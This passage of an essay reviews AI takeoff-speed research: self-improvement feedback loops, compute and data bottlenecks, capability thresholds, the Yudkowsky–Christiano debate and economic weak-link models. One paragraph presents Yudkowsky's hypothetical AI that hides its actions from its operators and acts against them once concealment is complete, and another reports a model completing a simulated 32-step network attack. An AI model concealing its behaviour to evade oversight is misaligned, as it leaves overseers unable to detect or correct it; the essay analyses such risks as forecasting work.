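Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this separation could end if a narrow system searching for better benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn efficiently on the job, which would quickly broaden what AI could do. They still think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. In that case, people who supervise AI research would have to adapt first, followed by people in fields such as computer security, where the same skills matter.

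An acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a thousand times as efficient reduces the total to just over 50. Training as a whole can never become more than twice as efficient this way. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt, and it could look like the start of an explosion while it lasted.

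### Computing power and data

Researchers disagree most about whether AI could keep improving its own software without more computing power. AI laboratories use much of their computing power for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If a laboratory has enough computing power for only a hundred experiments a week, a million AI researchers could choose those experiments more carefully but couldn't run more of them.

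Economists ask whether thought can substitute for experiments in AI research. If it can, researchers can get around a shortage of chips. If the two are strong complements, extra thought helps little without more chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate which is true in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do.

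Eth and Davidson argue that AI research might speed up even without more chips. When algorithms become more efficient, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small models. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems doing the research might also catch errors before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Eth and Davidson admit, though, that small experiments could become less informative as the best models grow, and that relying on such workarounds might slow progress. The possible slowdown is partly why they lower their estimate of r.

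Hans Gundlach and colleagues raise a different problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Cunningham and colleagues, they found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some improvements therefore pay off only when developers also have more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case,

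C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until someone buys more chips.

But researchers may have found algorithms that work at large scale because computing power was growing and they needed such algorithms. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems could look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Historical data can't show which view is right, because computing power was rising throughout. A better but expensive test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version with AI agents as the labour, or asking research managers how much more they would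 achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

Data might also become a bottleneck. Some of what looks like progress in algorithms is progress in choosing or producing training data. Filtering out bad text seems to be a one-time gain. AI systems may help create the material that models practise on later in training, especially if they can design tasks with checkable answers.

### Paying for more chips

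In practice, the supply of chips is unlikely to stay fixed, because companies can spend the money they earn from better AI on more computing power. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback loop with a technological one, in which research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive.

Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration may do so together. Suppose, as an invented example, that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. If only one technology improved, its progress would slow, because 0.6 is less than one. If both improve by 1%, research on each speeds up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. With more sectors,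 Davidson and colleagues put all the effects in a table and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which is the equivalent of the 1.1 in this example. Growth becomes explosive when the eigenvalue exceeds one.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. That is much slower than Eth and Davidson's scenario, in which the first fully automated researchers might produce dramatically better AI within months, but the simulated growth doesn't depend on software improving without new chips. Davidson and colleagues find that the result still holds with bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback loops through the wider economy to be slower than those inside AI research, and leave the wider loops out of their calculation of the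 threshold.

### The length of each round

Ord objects that many of these models treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better algorithm could immediately be used to find the next one. But somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help. Ord calls the time one full cycle takes the generation time.

In an early model, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the research that doubled computer speeds every two years. After the first doubling, the systems would think twice as fast, so the second doubling would take one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the model predicts infinite speed.

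The next table uses shorter rounds. In the middle column, each round takes half as long as the one before. In the last column, no round can take less than three months.

| Round | Months elapsed, no minimum | Months elapsed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 24 |
| 5 | 23.25 | 27 |
| 10 | 23.98 | 42 |

A minimum round length reduces the number of rounds that fit into 24 months from infinitely many to four. A finite number of rounds can't produce infinite growth if each makes a finite improvement. Ord proves that infinite growth in finite time requires the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to more than any limit. Rounds can keep getting shorter and still fail the first condition. If they last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there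 is no date by which infinitely many have finished.

A minimum time per round makes less difference to people who have to adapt. If each round doubles capability, ten rounds raise it about a thousandfold, which takes almost 24 months without a minimum and 42 months with one. With the minimum, capability then keeps growing 16-fold a year. Ord himself warns that progress could be dangerously fast even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace.

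Several physical steps could set the minimum time for each round of AI improvement. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. AI can rewrite the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. Training could also set the minimum, since the longest runs last several months. Eth and Davidson think developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run took two months and each later run was 10% shorter than the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Ord doubts that runs could keep getting shorter indefinitely.

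People can also set a minimum time for each round of AI development. If a company spends two weeks testing every new model before using it for research, it can complete at most 26 rounds a year. Governments could require pauses at certain levels of capability, or limit how much capability may rise each month. Unlike the limits on making chips, these limits would last only as long as people kept to them, and a company that feared losing its lead would have a reason to shorten its tests. Even a strictly enforced three-month minimum would be too short if people needed a year to respond adequately.

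Ord expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the rounds, then settle into a fast exponential when they can't get any shorter, and finally level off as the technology approaches its limits. Measurements taken in the first phase can't show how the acceleration will end. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by the same amount each month, capability would never become infinite, even though the early figures would look like the start of an explosion to infinity. For the same reason, a total elasticity above one would be evidence of an explosion but not proof. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that their elasticities may change, so an acceleration could sustain itself for a while and then stop.

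### What AI companies have observed

The companies' own figures all point to rapid automation, but they measure different things. OpenAI's 100-fold increase was in the share of its research compute spent on running coding models. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity. METR estimated only a 1.9-fold speedup in the improvement of Anthropic's models. These figures cover different periods, but they get smaller as the measures get closer to actual progress. More code doesn't mean proportionally more discoveries, and some of the extra computing power presumably goes into work that nobody uses.

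Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace. The range of METR's estimate includes values above and below two, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Even a clear doubling would not show that progress had become self-sustaining, because AI companies have also been adding staff and chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. To show that AI alone was driving an acceleration, a company would have to separate AI's contribution from that of the added staff and chips.

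Tests of research ability also give mixed results. In April 2026 Anthropic compared decisions by Claude Mythos Preview and human researchers about how to continue a research project. The model's decisions were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models Anthropic released in 2025. METR gave agents a longer task, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. People who had worked on the problem estimated that each 1% gain took about $2,500 of human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run produced little further gain. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact relationship between spending and gains is uncertain, but they fit the idea that agents quickly find the easy improvements and then get stuck.

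There is less evidence on more open-ended research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's ideas. They also cite *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), in which Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra drew lessons from four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both taste (the choice of ideas) and execution. Four attempts can't establish how often AI fails, and newer models may do better. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an idea can look good before anyone has tried to carry it out.

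A model by Benjamin Jones (2025) offers a way to relate these findings to the pace of progress. In it, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Suppose engineering takes up half of a project's time and judgment the other half. If AI did the engineering instantly but people still had to supply all the judgment, the project would take half as long. Making the AI better at engineering would not shorten the project any further, but a modest improvement in its judgment could.

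Companies already hold much of the data needed to test these models. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord suggests that regulators could require companies to report how long each generation of AI takes. If several generations in a row took less time without the company adding staff or chips, that would be a much stronger warning than an increase in merged code.

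## Whether capabilities jump when a threshold is crossed

Most models of self-improvement produce a smooth curve, however steep it gets. Many warnings about AI assume a break in the curve, at human-level intelligence or some other threshold. People who expect such a break may be making any of three claims:

- Ability itself jumps. A slightly larger or better-designed system can suddenly do far more than the one before it.
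- Ability rises smoothly, but success jumps. A system that gets a little better at every step of a task goes from almost always failing the whole task to usually completing it.
- Ability rises smoothly, but its effect on society jumps. An employer ignores AI while it costs slightly more than her staff, and switches to it when it costs slightly less.

How much warning people get depends on which claim is true. They can anticipate a jump in success by measuring the separate steps of a task, and a jump in effect by comparing costs. If ability itself jumps, earlier measurements may give no warning.

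### A task with 32 steps

Suppose an AI agent has to get 32 steps right in a row. If it succeeds at each step independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p³². The last column of the table gives the average number of steps it completes before its first failure.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 |
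| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

A tester who recorded only whether the agent finished the task would see almost no progress until per-step reliability reached 90%, and then a steep rise, even though the number of steps completed correctly had been improving steadily from the start. The increase from 90% to 98% is also larger than it looks, because the agent makes a fifth as many errors.

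The steps in a real task are seldom independent. Suppose the agent understands the problem in half its attempts and gets 98% of steps right, but misunderstands it in the other half and gets only 82% right. Its average reliability per step is still 90%, but it completes the task 26% of the time instead of 3%. If an agent notices its failures and can try each step a second time, its reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 3% to 72%. But a single step that the agent can't do at all keeps its success rate at zero, however good it is at the other 31.

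The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The average rose by less than 40%, while full completions went from none to three in ten. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model that averaged 22 would finish about 46% of the time, which is compatible with 3 successes in 10, and a model that averaged 16 would finish about 20% of the time. Since Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, some of the later steps were probably harder than the rest.

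### Emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about jumps of this kind in language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On tasks such as three-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved steeply, so nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

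Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a four-digit answer rises from 50% to 90%, the share of answers it gets entirely right rises from 6% to 66%. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the curves became smooth. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing stricter scoring rules.

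Later work found that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even when the scoring gives partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed the same year that a little extra training on a task makes the jump appear in smaller models. They used this to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. So people may still get some warning of a real threshold, if somebody has thought to test for the ability.

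In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander recounts a dispute over GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that involved the same problem. On a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend. The writer Gwern objected that nobody had been able to tell from the trend which score would make a model useful. A smooth trend can predict a model's next score without showing what the model will be able to do. Christiano answered that forecasters should choose a measure that matters to them, such as the money people pay for AI or the jobs it does, and he expected those measures to rise gradually too.

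### Smooth progress with sudden effects

Suppose a company pays a translator $15 a page, and AI of the same quality costs $60 a page and halves in price each year. The AI costs $30 after one year, $15 after two and $7.50 after three. The company has no reason to switch for the first two years and a strong reason soon afterward, even though the price fell at the same rate throughout. If other companies pay translators anywhere from $5 to $40 a page, the first switches after about seven months and the last about three years after that, so the change can be gradual across an industry even when each company switches abruptly.

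The effect is more abrupt when a technology needs several qualities at once. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, so if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But early planes could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Planes became faster year after year without affecting the transatlantic record until 1919, when one with enough range crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Similarly, an AI system might improve at most parts of a job for years and be of little use to an employer until it acquired the last skill the job required.

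Grace thinks people could have predicted a similar jump that came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile cut the time needed to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a very high speed to go that far. Anyone who followed the trend in rocket speeds could have worked out that rockets would be far faster than planes as soon as they could cross an ocean. For AI, the equivalent would be to list the skills that a job or an attack requires and track the one AI is weakest at.

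In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their debate, Yudkowsky describes some thresholds that would be harder to observe. He points out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes far longer. He also imagines an AI system that wants to act against its operators. It would wait while it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, because the operators might notice the rest, and would act once it was certain of hiding everything. Its skill at concealment could improve smoothly while its behaviour changed suddenly, and its earlier behaviour would have given the operators no warning.

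*AGI is not a milestone* argues, by contrast, that no capability threshold has special significance and that AGI will have no immediate impact on the world. It also argues that comparing AGI to nuclear weapons leads to wrong predictions and bad policy. The argument is persuasive for uses of AI that depend on firms buying it and reorganising around it, but less so for a computer attack, because the victim doesn't have to adopt anything. An agent that completes 31 of the 32 steps may do little damage, while one that completes all 32 may take over the whole network that day.

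### The argument from human evolution

The best-known argument that ability itself can jump comes from human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split several million years ago, a short time in evolution. Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans. Although the first increase produced only a somewhat cleverer ape, the second produced a species that built cities and spacecraft.

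Yudkowsky infers that a small change in the design of a mind can greatly widen what it can do. Natural selection favoured people who were good at making hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains can also build nuclear power stations. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so the human brain can't have very many parts that a chimpanzee's lacks. AI developers might come across a similar change.

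In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for technology, science or culture, so it may have left simple improvements in those abilities unused for millions of years. AI developers aim directly for usefulness. If a simple change made their systems far more useful, they would probably find an early, weak version of it and improve it gradually. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would soar once it set one up, but few companies that care about profit would forget to do so.

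The researcher Richard Ngo examines this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argues that it works only if simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and if people are better than evolution at finding such changes in AI. He gives the first condition a 50% chance and the second 30%, and stresses that both figures are rough.

Ngo considers three possible reasons why other animals never developed advanced culture, and estimates how likely each is to be the most important:

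- Culture isn't very useful to a species without human-level memory, reasoning and social skills (40%).
- It would be useful, but selection doesn't favour it, partly because language needs both a speaker and a listener (45%).
- It is too complex for such a species to acquire (15%).

Christiano's reply fits the case where culture would be useful but selection doesn't favour it. The other two explanations leave more room for a jump. Suppose each animal copies a skill correctly from the previous one 90% of the time. On average, the skill is lost on about the tenth attempt. At 95%, it is lost on about the twentieth. As with reliability in the 32-step task, a small improvement in copying can greatly increase how much culture a species accumulates.

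Ngo also doubts that people would find every simple improvement to AI. Mainstream researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. If better ideas and more computing power multiply each other's effects, an idea overlooked for years produces a bigger jump when someone finally tries it, because much more computing power is available by then. Developers also train a network rather than design its inner workings, and they may train it on tasks that are easy to score instead of the abilities they want. If so, they could miss something important for much the same reason evolution did.

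In response to Ngo, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that simple changes probably did exist, so his case depends mostly on his second condition, that people would fail to find them. His doubts about whether people would find them are reasonable, but they show only that developers could overlook something important. He says that writing the analysis moved him only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

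In the human example, power came long after the change in brains. People with modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. Most of their power came from knowledge that accumulated over many generations. An AI system with a comparable advantage might not have to wait, because it could learn from the knowledge people have already written down.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano

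Christiano's general case assumes that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one will have almost as much effect on the world. Yudkowsky accepts the first assumption but rejects the second. He says that a nuclear reactor that almost sustained a chain reaction existed only an hour before the first one that did, and it produced no useful power. He also says that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

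Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree in the same way about self-improvement. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers that the mediocre version might come only a month, or even an hour, earlier. Nuclear chain reactions show how much a small change can matter near a threshold. A reaction's multiplication factor is the average number of new events that each event causes. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has almost died out, while one with a factor of 1.001 is about 22,000 times its starting size and still growing.

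After 100 rounds, however, the two reactions are still at 90% and 111% of their starting size. Crossing the threshold changes whether the process shrinks or grows, but how sudden the change seems depends on the length of a round. A round takes a fraction of a second in a reactor. If a round of AI improvement took a week, 100 rounds would take nearly two years. Alexander also objects that AI research has no equivalent of neutrons escaping or being absorbed, since researchers keep each improvement they find. He concludes that Yudkowsky's argument requires a period in which better AI contributes almost nothing to research, followed by a sudden change, and that there is little evidence for this pattern. The partial automation that AI companies now report also fits Christiano's expectation better, because AI was already contributing to research well before it could do all of it.

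AlphaGo is a better example for Yudkowsky, because it broke the earlier trend in how well programs played Go. Christiano thinks such jumps happen when few people are working on a problem. If companies invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, he would expect them to fill in the intermediate steps. His explanation makes sense, but it implies that a neglected line of research could still produce a jump.

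Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a near-term prediction they disagreed on. They settled on a bet about how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky giving an early win somewhat higher odds. AI's gold-medal result in 2025 favours Yudkowsky's forecast, but fast progress along a smooth curve could also have produced it. Smooth trends so far don't settle the larger argument either, because Yudkowsky also expects world output to stay close to its trend until a sudden end. Christiano is less certain than his role in the debate suggests. At the time of Alexander's summary, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

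### Jumps in the history of technology

Counting how often technologies have jumped is one way to avoid choosing convenient examples. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for developments that might have been abrupt, using the researchers' own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others. It then collected historical data on 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship sizes to the performance of chess programs.

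They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity rose by 2 units a year until it reached 600, and the next record, five years later, was 800. At the earlier rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump "moderate" at 10 to 100 years and "large" at 100 years or more. They called it "robust" only if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

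Twenty of the 38 trends had jumps of at least ten years, 88 in total. Only 20 of the jumps were robust, and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events and affected 12 trends. The table shows some of them.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
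| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

The size of some of these jumps depends heavily on the choice of measure. The telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that bent upward as steeply as the earlier data did. Features such as the size of a ship or the height of a building jumped much more often than measures of overall performance. That fits Christiano's argument that the things people work hardest to improve tend to improve smoothly,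 though Grace lists it as a question for further study.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies. Large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or about 1% per decade. Before the full count, AI Impacts put the default chance of a jump quite low in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* and found the arguments that AGI would be an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so". The full count made Grace think jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

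The study found no jumps in either of its AI trends, which were the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 and the accuracy of image recognition up to 2012. But it measured a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, and on a steep trend, ten years of progress is an enormous amount. With the time horizon doubling every four months, AI could go overnight from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about eight working years, and the study would not count even a moderate jump. Its results are evidence against sudden departures from a trend, but they can't show that people will have time to adapt to the trend itself.

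In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace describes this link between jumps and changes in the rate of progress as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, people should expect faster progress after a jump.

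### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the start of September, on the foundation's standard setup.

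This was extremely fast, but it doesn't meet AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity, because there was no earlier trend to depart from and AI Impacts excludes cases where a measure first rises from zero. The scoring also makes the rise look steeper. Each level's score depends on the square of the player's efficiency, so an agent that needs ten times as many actions as people gets 1%, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. An agent could therefore have improved a lot at the games before its score rose much.

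The July result suggests steady progress rather than a single leap. If we treat the scores as success rates, the odds of success roughly tripled each month, both from March to July and from July to September. Three results from two companies are too few to establish a trend, but they show no obvious break. AI also did not improve this suddenly at everything. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5 had thirteen months earlier, which is close to the pace since 2024.

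Astra's score also depended on the software around the model. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, 37 points higher than with the standard setup. The model was the same, so the difference can't count as progress over time, but it shows that a company could make an existing system much more useful by changing the software that connects it to a task. A regulator who tested only the standard setup would have underestimated what Astra could do on the day it came out.

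## Economic and physical bottlenecks in theory

A drug company with a perfect chemist would still have to test its drugs in people. Most of what AI could change depends partly on steps like this, that faster thinking alone doesn't speed up. How much these steps slow overall progress depends on how much of the work they make up and whether anyone can find a way around them.

### Speeding up part of a process

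Take a project that lasts 1,000 days, with 900 days of work that AI can do and 100 days of work that it can't. If AI does its part 1,000 times faster, the 900 days shrink to less than one, and the project takes 100.9 days. AI has made the project only about 9.9 times as fast. The general formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

where s is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster it does that share.

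| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

Once AI is fast, making it even faster matters much less than extending it to more of the work. If AI does 90% of a 1,000-day project a thousand times faster and the rest proceeds at its original speed, the project takes about 101 days. Making the AI infinitely fast would save less than one more day, but extending the thousandfold speedup to 99% of the work would cut the total to about 11 days.

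The formula assumes that the amount of slow work stays the same. When thinking becomes much faster, people may plan projects to need less slow work, for example by running one well-chosen experiment instead of five. If they cut the 100 slow days to 20, the project becomes 48 times as fast.

A bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that people can keep up. A tenfold speed-up is much smaller than a thousandfold one, but it still turns a ten-year project into a one-year project. A regulator who needs two years to respond would then be too late.

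### Inputs that need each other

Amdahl's law is about time. Economists more often ask how much a given mix of inputs can produce. Let A be the amount of work AI does and H the amount people do, and suppose that output is

Y = 2AH / (A + H)

If A and H are both 1, output is 1. Raising A to 10 gives 1.82, and raising it to 1,000 gives just under 2. Output never more than doubles, however much AI there is, because people's contribution stays the same.

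If AI could do everything people do, the formula would be Y = (A + H)/2, and output would rise without limit as A did. Economists describe the range between these cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The first formula has a σ of 0.5. The table shows how output changes as AI increases at other values of σ, if people's work stays the same and both inputs begin with equal weight.

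| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as much AI | 1,000 times as much AI | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor (σ) is below 1, output has a ceiling because both inputs are essential. If σ is 1 or above, enough AI can make up for any shortage of people. Two economists who agree about how good AI will be can therefore expect very different futures if one puts σ at 0.3 and the other at 1.

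The human work that limits output also becomes more valuable. In the first formula, an extra hour of human work adds four times as much output when AI is unlimited as when A and H are equal. If pay for the remaining human tasks rises accordingly, companies have a stronger reason to automate them too.

### Weak links in the economy

The economist Michael Kremer published a well-known model of this idea in 1993. He named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The shuttle's other parts, however good, could not make up for a bad seal. Economists now call any such essential step a weak link.

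Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in 2017. In their model, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, machines and people each perform a given task at a constant productivity, and the modellers choose how fast automation spreads from task to task. Bottlenecks may then hold growth down, but growth can still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

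The model also offers a reason why automation has not already accelerated growth. If machines take over a tenth of the remaining human tasks each decade, they take 10 tasks out of 100 in the first decade and 9 out of 90 in the second. Each time, people can spend about 11% more time on each task they still do, so growth can stay steady even as machines take over most of the work. Such a model has to fit the historical record. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, the combustion engine, computers and the internet.

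In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) accepts that AI may transform the economy more than any of these did, but expects weak links to delay the gains. He observes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Computers can do calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide which ones are worth doing.

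Jones and Christopher Tonetti work out how much the economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of the economy's total costs today. Software is about 2% of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only 2% richer, and with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, less than 1% richer.

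They then apply the formula to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of national income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, the gain is 19%, which their draft rounds down to 18%. At 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 it would be almost 240%. The small gain depends heavily on the assumption that other work is hard to replace with cognitive work.

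The 19% gain doesn't measure how much people would have to adjust. In this example, the tasks that now earn half of all wages would cost nothing, and the tens of millions of Americans who do them would need other work, yet GDP would rise by less than it normally does in ten years. The formula also compares two states of the economy without giving the time between them.

### Simulating the transition

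Jones and Tonetti first look at the past to estimate the timing. They find that a company gains nothing when it first replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than workers. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at a given task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. After twenty years at that rate, the machine does the task for about half a worker's cost. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the United States would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra workers and equipment do not explain.

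These estimates rest on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and concluded that the automated share of tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation had proceeded half as fast as this, their estimate of the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Their simulations let better machines produce ideas, which lead to still better machines. In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where machines' advantage over workers has grown by 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes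 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives 13% growth for 2040 in this scenario and concludes that growth could explode, but slowly.

In the first simulation, growth rises in almost the same way for 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always have to do 3% of them. The two cases differ noticeably only once the economy gets close to the limit. Ordinary growth statistics could therefore look reassuring for decades without showing which future was coming.

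Both simulations use historical rates, so they can't show what happens if AI departs from past trends more sharply than computers did. The second also begins with growth at twice the usual American rate, so it describes a hypothetical economy. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Either path would be extraordinary, because an economy doubles in less than six years at 13% annual growth and in less than three at 30%.

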